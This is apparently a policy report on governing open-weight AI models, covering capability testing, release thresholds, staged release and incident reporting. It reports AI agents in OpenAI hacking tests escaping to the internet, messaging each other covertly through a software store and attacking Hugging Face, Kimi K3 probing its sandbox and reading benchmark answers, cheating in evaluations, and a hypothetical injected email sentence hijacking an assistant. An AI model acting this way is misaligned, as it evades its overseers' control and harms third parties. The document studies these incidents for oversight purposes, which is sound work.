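| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
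| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The two institutes used different tests and both matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to the same closed model, which is good evidence that neither result was a fluke. But the gap between open and closed models varies with the task. V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best at hacking even then. AISI trusts its long simulations less because it has only a few, and it cannot always tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

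The gap between closed and open-weight models gives governments time to prepare. When a closed model shows a new hacking ability, defenders who can use it have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similar model. In that time, a government can arrange access to the closed model for hospitals, banks and the maintainers of widely used software, and warn those who are slow to install updates. If it sees the model before release, it gains a little more time.

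A four-month delay is long enough to patch a browser, but probably not to replace a hospital's old equipment. The delay also helps only those with access to the closed model, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The open model may also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

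The estimate is also not a forecast. AISI warned that it could not tell whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, four months after Mythos Preview, came within two points of that model on Anthropic's test of 100 hacking tasks. At least on that test, defenders had no more time than the shortest lag in AISI's range.

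### The American review and the models it leaves out

The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 could have let the US government examine open-weight models before release. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government and selected "trusted partners" access for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

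Developers may learn little from the process. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the government will share results only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for replying. The firm also notes that a company has few ways to challenge a decision that its model is covered.

Companies may also find it hard to decline. 高 reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline, and that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a risk to national security.

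The review exempts open-weight models, including those of developers such as Nvidia, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. It also excludes all Chinese models. 高 reports that officials told companies they would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now.

The exemption probably still holds, though it is hard to be sure while the framework remains unpublished. Neither CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (September 2026) nor Conner's October article suggests that the White House has changed its position on open models.

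CAISI can still test open-weight models outside this review, as it did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It also has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for hacking, biological and chemical risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. An American company could ask for such a test before publishing its weights, but the framework gives it no reason to.

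Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the exemption is a mistake. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to stop the government from restricting Chinese open models. He agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but says this doesn't justify exempting such models from safety requirements.

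One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks that is no reason to exempt the new model from testing. He also argues that the United States would have more influence in its safety talks with China if every model, foreign or domestic, had to meet American safety rules to enter the US market.

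Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued against early restrictions on models themselves. They say that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence, and that restricting them would leave the market to a few developers of closed models. Other critics say that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, though their developers can cut off customers who do. A better answer is that the American review measures hacking ability, which a model keeps after someone removes its safeguards.

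The industry's arguments are stronger against restrictions than against tests. A month of testing does not stop a company from publishing its weights, and it would not reduce competition much. But MacCarthy also says the reviews would be effective only if models that fail were banned. A developer who expects testing to lead to a ban has good reason to oppose the tests.

Secrecy makes the problem worse for small companies. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to big companies. It would be unfair to hold those developers to rules they have not read. If the White House wants the framework to cover open models, it should first publish whatever parts it can. It could also limit the review to models near the frontier.

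### From separate tests to shared ones

Other countries have the same interest in knowing what an open-weight model can do. If each tests it alone, they will repeat one another's work and may get results they cannot compare. To share the work, they would have to agree on a protocol, practise using it together, report results in a comparable form, and accept one another's findings.

The main forum for sharing government testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK is coordinating it in 2026, according to AISI. China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come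 from, is not a member.

The network published its first guidance on a common protocol in July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises testers to decide what they want to measure before they start, and to mark every model's answers by the same rules. Testers need not word the questions identically for every model, because a model may score below its ability on wording that suits another. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The guidance also suggests keeping some questions or answers private so that developers cannot train on them.

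The guidance covers automated tests such as multiple-choice questions, but leaves out much of what matters most for open-weight models: attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. A country that followed it could measure GLM-5.2's knowledge, but would get little help measuring what an attacker could do with the model. Members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

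Joint exercises show whether people in different countries can follow the same protocol and get the same result. In one that AISI reported in July 2025, institutes tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information to improve testing methods. At a meeting in San Diego that December, institutes reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests, but they did not settle how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and permissions around the model.

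Pairs of countries have gone further than the network. The UK and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and later that year they tested two closed models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before release. Their assessment of Kimi K3 is the clearest example of such cooperation on a model whose weights were about to become public. Two governments with long experience of sharing secrets will find this easier than ten members with very different resources, so their progress is weak evidence of how quickly the whole network could do the same.

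For test results to be comparable, a report has to give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. That includes the exact version of the model, how much the testers compressed it, which tools it had, which safeguards were on, how many attempts it made and how long it could work on each. Small choices can affect the score. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one published the same month. AISI has found that agents' measured ability changes when they can use more computing power. It also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so testers should explain how they checked for cheating.

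The Canadian institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding effective ways around safeguards and hazardous questions about weapons or hacking. Institutes could still share this material with one another privately.

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test result without repeating the test. Suppose Singapore tests a new model for hacking ability and Kenya accepts the score. Kenya saves the cost and can instead test something Singapore didn't, such as how the model behaves in Swahili. Each government would still decide for itself how to respond to the score. For this to work, Kenya has to trust the Singaporean testers, know that they tested the same weights that Kenyans are downloading, and agree with them on what the test measures.

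The network is still some way from this. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and a country that accepts a score has to know what it means. Closed models may also face a legal obstacle. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments.

### What open weights make possible, and what they don't

That obstacle does not arise once a model's weights are public. Any country can download them and repeat a test without asking the developer or another government. It can also modify the model and run tampering tests that a company may not allow on its service. The developer cannot change a copy that someone else holds, so a team that repeats the test a year later can use the same model. Countries can also check one another's results by rerunning a sample of the tasks and comparing scores, whereas with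 closed models they often have to take one another's word.

But the institutes can do all this only after release, when nobody can take the model back. Kimi K3 was a partial exception, because Moonshot opened its service 11 days before the planned release of the weights. In that time the institutes published a warning about what the model could do, although the hosting arrangements limited their tests.

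Secret tests also require others to trust results they cannot fully check. Z.ai can rerun ExploitBench and dispute the score, but it cannot do that with PortBench. If an institute publishes its questions, however, they soon end up in training data. Institutes could reduce the need for trust by exchanging secret tests with a few partners, or by having each country write its own questions to the same specification. If several secret tests gave similar results, outsiders would have better reason to believe the results.

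A country that is allowed to download a model may still lack the means to test it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of the most advanced chips available, and Kimi K3 is far too large for an ordinary laboratory server. A small institute could rent access to the model through a hosting company, but CAISI warns that tests run this way may give different results, especially tests of safeguards. The French institute advises teams with limited resources to begin with light tests and go deeper only when the results could affect a decision. This approach is sensible for most models, but light tests can miss the most important hacking skills.

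Testing can itself be dangerous. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened its security. AISI is one of the most experienced institutes, so a new one would do better to send staff to work with a stronger partner, or to accept the partner's results on hacking and test something safer itself, than to start by running dangerous agents on its own.

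The hardest problem is political. CAISSI's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists among the centre's duties assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI (2026) said it would advocate for US interests within the network. CAISI also has an agreement to support testing for federal purchasing, so its findings may affect what the government buys. Hedlin links to CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment when warning that China could spread "more dangerous models", and the same article calls for tens of billions of dollars in support for American competitors.

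A Chinese company could reasonably ask whether such an institute would treat it fairly. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI kept the American companies' extra filters on but gave the Chinese models none. It explained that people who run those models themselves would have no such filters. This fairly tests what a downloaded model will refuse, but a careless reader could mistake it for a comparison of how responsible the companies are.

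Still, CAISI's results do not look like propaganda, because some of them favor Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and it credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking. AISI's separate tests support CAISI's main finding about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. But the UK is a close American ally, so AISI's agreement may not persuade Beijing. A rerun by Singapore would be more persuasive, and one by a Chinese laboratory more persuasive still. Because the models' weights are public, either could rerun the tests without waiting for China to join the network.

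## Common risk thresholds and staged release

Countries can agree on how a model scored in a hacking test and still disagree about whether its developer should publish the weights. A risk threshold settles that question in advance. It is a level of capability or danger at which a developer must take extra precautions or hold the model back. A common threshold is one that several developers or governments apply in the same way.

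To set a common threshold, governments and developers would choose a harm, such as break-ins at companies, and a test that tracks it. They would then pick a score, agree on how testers should tamper with the model before measuring it, and write down what a developer must do if its model reaches that score. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports results on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser software. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. With a hypothetical threshold of 40%, Moonshot could have published Kimi K3 at once, but Z.ai would have had to do more before publishing GLM-5.3. With a threshold of 60%, neither company would have had to wait.

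Small differences in procedure could determine whether a model near the threshold is cleared. For example, a threshold of 23% would have fallen between the two scores that CAISI reported for GLM-5.2, so whether the model was cleared would have depended on which score was used.

Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, even though a United Nations scientific panel considers shared thresholds urgent.

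### Why the threshold may be lower for open weights

Suppose two models can each complete 40 of 100 hacking tasks. One is closed, and its filters and account bans stop attackers from getting help with 30 of the 40, leaving 10. The other is open-weight, so attackers can remove its refusals and get help with all 40. A government that wants attackers to get help with no more than 20 tasks can accept the closed model but not the open one. Under that limit, an open-weight model could be able to complete at most 20 tasks, while a closed model with equally effective controls could be able to complete up to 80.

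Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion without numbers. They distinguish ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's. The model developer can refuse some of these people access to a closed service, but published weights are available to all of them at once, including the groups best able to remove the safeguards for everyone else.

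The threshold also needs a margin for capabilities that people will later train into the model. GLM-5.2 would have stayed well below the hypothetical 40% threshold, yet Z.ai raised the score from 24.4% to 54.4% by training the same base model further. A developer that tests only the version it plans to release should therefore set the threshold well below the level that worries it. Alternatively, it can run a full tampering test, which gives a better estimate but costs much more.

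Setting a lower risk threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones assumes that the controls on closed models work. A closed model with weak controls should face nearly the same threshold as an open one. Open weights also help defenders, and the framework allows thresholds to rise as people work together to find and fix more of the dangers. The case for a lower threshold is therefore strongest on the day of release, when attackers already have the model and defenders have had little time to use it.

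### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework meant to make this reasoning usable. Under it, a developer considers four dimensions together.

The deployment environment is where and under what conditions people will run the model. A company that offers a closed service controls much of this. But the same open weights may be run in a hospital, a bank and a hobbyist's home, under different laws and with different oversight or none.

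The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. Threat sources include attackers, flaws in the model, and mistakes by the people who run it.

The enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards. For an open-weight model, this means the most harmful things it could do after someone has tampered with it. Tse and colleagues pay particular attention to bottlenecks, which are abilities that largely determine whether a harmful plan can succeed. One example could be turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

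Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it. Good software security and checks by companies that make DNA to order both increase resilience.

A model crosses the threshold when the environment, the threat source and the capability together pose more risk than society's resilience can absorb. Nobody can calculate this because the dimensions have no units, and Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each. This lets a developer consider things a score would miss. For example, the same model might be too dangerous in March but acceptable in September if banks and hospitals have repaired their systems by then.

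Two honest developers could apply the rule to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Tse and colleagues accept that actors will disagree because they tolerate different amounts of risk. The rule is reasonable advice for one company, but it does not set a common threshold.

Resilience is especially hard to agree on. The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but weights published in Beijing reach every country on the same day. Very few strong models will pass if governments judge them by the resilience of the least prepared country, but using the developer's own country as the standard leaves everyone else bearing a risk they had no say in. Governments would have to agree on whose resilience to use before they could apply the rule together.

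The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, so the developer restricts access or opens it in stages, for example by admitting vetted researchers or offering the model as a service while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release and re-evaluates the model. A companion framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab describes the unacceptable outcomes that put a model in the red zone, including some in hacking and biology.

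A model belongs in the green zone only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or trained for harm. The yellow zone is poorly suited to open weights, as Tse and colleagues recognise, because many of its precautions stop working once the weights are released. A developer should therefore publish a yellow-zone model's weights only after the model has moved into the green zone. That could happen because new tests show it is less dangerous than the developer feared, or because defenders have become better prepared, but not merely because time has passed.

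Under the framework, developers should also retest a model after material changes, including a change in how they release it. A company that tested its model for a hosted service would have to test it again before publishing the weights. Developers should also periodically review whether a series of small increases has changed where the threshold should be.

The framework, which Z.ai co-wrote, presents the company's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access. Much of the framework would still constrain Z.ai if the company followed it strictly. But a rule without numerical thresholds leaves Z.ai plenty of room to decide that its next model has passed.

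### Who decides, and on what evidence

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, give outsiders a larger role in *Beyond the Binary*. They want government AI institutes to lead on thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Formal international standards would be better still, they argue, but take too long to write. They put the burden of proof on the developer, who should open a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. The developer can present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that connects test results to a specific claim that the model is safe enough.

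Most models would probably remain open under this approach. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, vetted researchers could download it, much as they can access medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could run experiments without receiving the weights. The sandbox is safer, because a single leak by a vetted researcher would make the weights public. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

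In July 2026, Thinking Machines proposed that the developer decide how to release a model, choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. The developer would consider whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. It might first give a small group access to a hosted version, then open that version to the public under monitoring, and release the weights last. Before releasing the weights, it could also let customers fine-tune the model on its computers without receiving the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage, but the stage is still useful because the developer can revoke access.

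| Proposal | Who decides | Main evidence | What happens to a riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | The developer, with outside audits for models beyond the closed frontier | Tampering tests, comparison with existing models, a judgement of resilience | Restricted or staged access, or suspension |
| Özcan and colleagues | The developer, under thresholds that institutes and specialists help set | Tests against specific threats, possibly a safety case | Vetted downloads or a sandbox, perhaps never full release |
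| Thinking Machines | The developer | Its own tests, outside testers, fine-tuning to remove refusals, the state of defences | Hosted access that widens as the evidence allows |

The proposals differ most on what to do when the evidence is unclear. Özcan and colleagues would keep the model restricted until the developer had made its case for release. Thinking Machines has not said how uncertainty should affect the decision, or what change in a model's abilities should stop it from moving to the next stage. It plans to publish those conditions later, and describes its post as a "high-level framework, not a complete release standard".

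The company's Inkling models were an easy case, since they were well short of the frontier. Even so, only one of the "four independent organizations" that tested them, FAR.AI, examined weapons and hacking. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at vulnerable users, and Apollo Research at behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Those are sensible things to test, but most of the outside evidence about catastrophic misuse had to come from FAR.AI.

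### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was a harder case. According to Z.ai's model card, the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company had expected as training increased. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced the model but held back the weights. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the company's plan for selected security partners to "first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings", with full access to follow in two weeks.

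Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that day that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai would also reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before. Wagner was not a neutral source, since his employer went on to write the framework with Z.ai, but he is probably right about the precedent. Moonshot had planned a similar wait for Kimi K3's weights, apparently without citing safety.

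Access to the model then widened, although its weights were still on hold. Later in August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed prices for using it through subscriptions and Z.ai's own service. By then the company had also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. If Flash had much of the larger model's hacking skill, delaying the release of the larger model's weights achieved less than it seemed to. A common threshold would have to apply to each model separately, based on what it can do.

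Z.ai published the full weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, after what it described as two additional weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies but not small hosting companies, and criminal gangs would ignore it.

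The restriction on sensitive functions had the same weakness, since Z.ai could enforce it only on its own service. According to Axios, the company had conceded at launch that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

Outsiders have largely confirmed Z.ai's claims about the model's abilities. On September 17, 20 days after the weights came out, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with the rise in Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores.

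Fasano and colleagues, of Anthropic, concluded that the model's lax safeguards significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, but said defenders could benefit too. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried using the model to find bugs and that he expected its low price to help defenders. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it another step towards an "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking capabilities.

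Z.ai deserves credit for admitting the danger, publishing unflattering comparisons with closed models and delaying the release. But the evidence on the model card does not justify releasing the weights. The card describes the settings of the hacking tests in great detail but gives no results for refusals or tampering. Under the framework, GLM-5.3 belonged in the green zone only if the risk was acceptable after someone had removed its safeguards or trained it for harmful uses. The framework came out months later, so Z.ai broke no promise. Still, the card does not show whether the company tested a version without safeguards, or what result would have led it to withhold the weights.

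### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that developers are judging their own models. A company that delays a release loses customers and attention, so it has a reason to find that its model is safe. Written policies do not necessarily help. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit Meta to publishing one.

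The best reply is to let outsiders test the model while it is available only as a service. CAISI and its British counterpart needed only a week to publish their limited assessment of Kimi K3. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for twice that long, so an institute with access from the first day could have published a preliminary report before they came out. Checks after release, like the Japanese and American ones, can only expose a careless developer and make the next one more careful.

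A rival may also release first. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks after its May update. Those benchmarks did not measure this risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But the example shows that one company's caution may achieve little when another has no comparable rule.

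This objection is strong for a developer that is catching up but weaker for one that is ahead. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, it could not say that an equally capable hacking model was already available for download, because GLM-5.3 was 22 points ahead of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. Attackers without access to a comparable closed model would have had to wait for another developer to catch up. A common threshold would therefore be useful even if it bound only the few companies likely to reach it first. Those companies would still want assurance that the others would wait too, because a firm that held back alone could lose its lead for good.

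The complaint that delay favours large firms has more merit. Özcan and colleagues admit that vetting users and running sandboxes requires ongoing funding and staff, which a small developer may not have. Developers are also likely to give early access to organisations they already know. Z.ai criticised Anthropic's restricted access on these grounds, arguing that small security teams and open-source maintainers need advanced tools too.

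Much of this depends on how long the delay lasts and how many models it covers. A two-week delay is a small burden for a company that can train a model with 753 billion parameters, and Tse and colleagues would ask much less of developers whose models are well below the frontier. Developers can also reserve some early access for small defenders. If restrictions last for years, though, the critics are right, because access would depend on the developer's opinion of each applicant, and a hospital in a poor country would probably be a low priority.

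Finally, a staged release of weights still ends with publishing them, which cannot be undone. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month and listed 37 compressed versions. Developers may learn less from the monitored stage than they hope, because an attacker who knows that the weights will be public in two weeks has little reason to use a service that keeps logs. Customers' behavior under monitoring is also a poor guide to what others will do without it.

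A two-week delay gives defenders some time, but it adds little to the lag of several months that AISI measured. It is too short to make society much more resilient, so under the framework's rule it could rarely make an unacceptable release acceptable.

Thinking Machines has a better answer, which is that a staged release need not end with publishing the weights. If tests go badly, the developer can keep offering the model only as a hosted service until defences improve or a safer version is ready. This is credible only if a bad result can change the plan. Z.ai told the public on the first day when to expect the weights, and released them on schedule. Next time it could also announce, before testing begins, which result would make it delay the release.

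## Reporting incidents and passing on warnings

Testing before release will miss some problems, and a developer that has published its weights will usually hear about them from someone else. A researcher may find a weakness, or a hospital may trace an attack to a copy of the model that a stranger modified. Both have information that others could use, but they may not know whom to tell.

| Information | Who usually has it first | Who needs it |
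|---|---|---|
| A flaw: a weakness in a model, such as a hidden text that hijacks it | Outside researchers, or the developer | Developers, modifiers, hosts and application builders |
| An incident: an event in which an AI system contributed to harm | The victim, and whoever has the logs | Other likely victims, the developer, the authorities |
| A near miss: an event in which it almost did | The company or tester involved, often nobody else | Anyone running similar models or tests |
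| Intelligence about misuse: who is abusing models, and with what accounts and methods | Companies that run models as a service, security firms, police | Other hosts and likely targets |

With an open-weight model, the logs that would reveal misuse belong to a host or sit on the attacker's computer, where nobody else can read them. For open and closed models alike, near misses are the most likely to go unreported, because no victim complains and the company involved gains little by disclosing them.

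The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI companies, distinguishes reporting an incident from responding to one. Reports go one way, usually from a company to an authority, within a set time after the event. During a response, the incident is still going on, and the people affected all have to share information with each other. A law that only requires reports to a regulator may therefore do little to protect others who could be harmed in the following days.

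### One flaw in two models

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain sentence hidden in an email makes an AI assistant forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The flaw and dates in this example are invented.

If the model is closed, the researcher writes to the developer on Monday morning. The developer reproduces the problem and by evening is blocking the sentence with a filter. On Tuesday it searches its logs, finds two customers whose mail leaked, and warns them. It retrains the model over the next few weeks and moves every customer to the new version, including those who never heard about the flaw. Then the researcher publishes the details.

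If the model is open-weight, Monday is much the same, except that the developer can install the filter only on its own service. It spends two weeks training a corrected version, then posts the new weights with a notice. Others then have to act. A company that fine-tuned the old version on legal contracts has to fine-tune the new one and test it. Someone who published a compressed copy has to make another, if they are still interested. A host can switch to the new weights, but some of its customers want the old version because their software depends on it. A clinic that downloaded a compressed copy last spring isn't on anyone's mailing list. The developer can't search the clinic's logs, so it may never learn whether anyone used the sentence.

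The researcher also has no safe time to publish details about the open model. Attackers can use them against old copies for years, whereas details about the closed model are nearly harmless once the developer has fixed its service. But if the researcher says nothing, the clinic has no reason to update. The best notice would include a step the clinic can take with the weights it already has, such as requiring a person's approval before the assistant sends mail.

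How much a warning achieves depends on whom the flaw hurts. The clinic is the victim, so it would fix the problem if it knew. But if the flaw lets users get around the model's refusals, the person who would have to install the correction may be the one who wants the harmful answer, and that person can remove the refusals anyway. Hosts can still use such a warning to add filters. For open-weight models, though, most of the benefit is likely to come from warnings about flaws that endanger the people running the model.

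### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case in which several organisations each held part of a warning. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, a few days after detecting the attack. The company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models on its site. Such tampering could have spread the damage to everyone who downloaded them. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the attack to the police. It did not know whether the attacker had used a closed or an open-weight model.

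Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through. When commercial models proved unusable, they turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on the company's own machines also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, though it said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial services.

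OpenAI did not yet know that its models had carried out the attack during a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up and had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies compared these details and concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack.

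On July 21 OpenAI (2026) made its role public. It later found that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the attack, and it promised to notify the owners of affected services. It also gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets vetted defenders use its models for security work, though this access would have been more useful a week earlier. On July 24 Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more information. By then OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not given a date. It published the report on August 26, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day.

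OpenAI had some of the most useful warnings before the attack but never shared them outside the company. In late May, an internal team saw an agent get onto the internet without authorization and exchange messages with other agents through a shared software store. On June 27, an alert led responders to similar activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The store broke down on July 4. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling that failure did not know the agents had used the store as a message board or understand what that meant. They fixed the problems they had found and the hacking tests resumed on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

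OpenAI handled the ordinary software flaw much better. On July 5 it found that agents had taken control of the store, and by July 6 it had told JFrog, which makes the software. Security staff know how to report a software flaw, and JFrog could issue a fix. It was less clear who should be told about the agents' behaviour, even within one company.

Hugging Face was lucky that the models were running on OpenAI's computers, because OpenAI had alerts, logs and staff who could recognise the credentials. If a criminal had been running downloaded weights on rented machines, no developer could have come forward on July 20 to explain what had happened. Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own logs and anything other victims or the rental company told it. This is why misuse intelligence matters so much for open-weight models. Victims can compare an attacker's accounts, tools and methods even if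 nobody can identify the model.

### The Kimi K3 test

Three weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, the American company Frontier Security announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test. Frontier had put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, and given it a hacking puzzle. The sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed a few sites that programs use to install software, including GitHub, where people share code. The model checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the official copy of the test from GitHub and read the answer, according to Frontier's report, which is quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026).

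Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AISI. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the episode showed that Kimi K3 lacked safeguards that other advanced models have. According to 量子位's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), AISI told Wired that Frontier's claims about the sandbox were inaccurate and irresponsible, because users have to configure Inspect for their own needs and AISI publishes instructions for doing so. According to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), Moonshot declined to comment when the newspaper asked.

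"Escape" is a strong word for visiting a site that the sandbox allowed. The model did not break into anything or harm anyone, so this was a near miss at most. It is also weak evidence that Kimi K3 is unusually reckless, since Frontier's own report said that any sufficiently capable agent would find such a route. Frontier's better reason for concern, reported in The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), is that anyone could already download Kimi K3, whereas the American models that had recently attacked real companies were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered for testing.

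Other testers needed this warning most. If their sandboxes had the same opening, their published scores might reflect a model's ability to find the answers rather than work them out. Frontier advised them to block all connections by default and to read the record of what a model did, not only its score. This is good advice, but it reached the public as part of a story about a runaway Chinese model.

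The story also changed as it spread. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, places the test in the UK. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Frontier ran the test independently, using software that anyone can get. Someone who read only the monitor's entry could easily conclude that the British government had lost control of a model.

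### The OECD's common form

A better form would prevent some of these mistakes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has published one that any country can use. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 questions from four existing schemes, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 to fill gaps.

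Only seven of the resulting 29 fields are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Severity runs from "hazard" through "serious hazard", "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster". A hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss. The OECD's monitor classed the Kimi K3 test as a hazard. The optional fields include the date, the country, the industry, how independently the system was acting, what anyone did in response, and how to reproduce the event.

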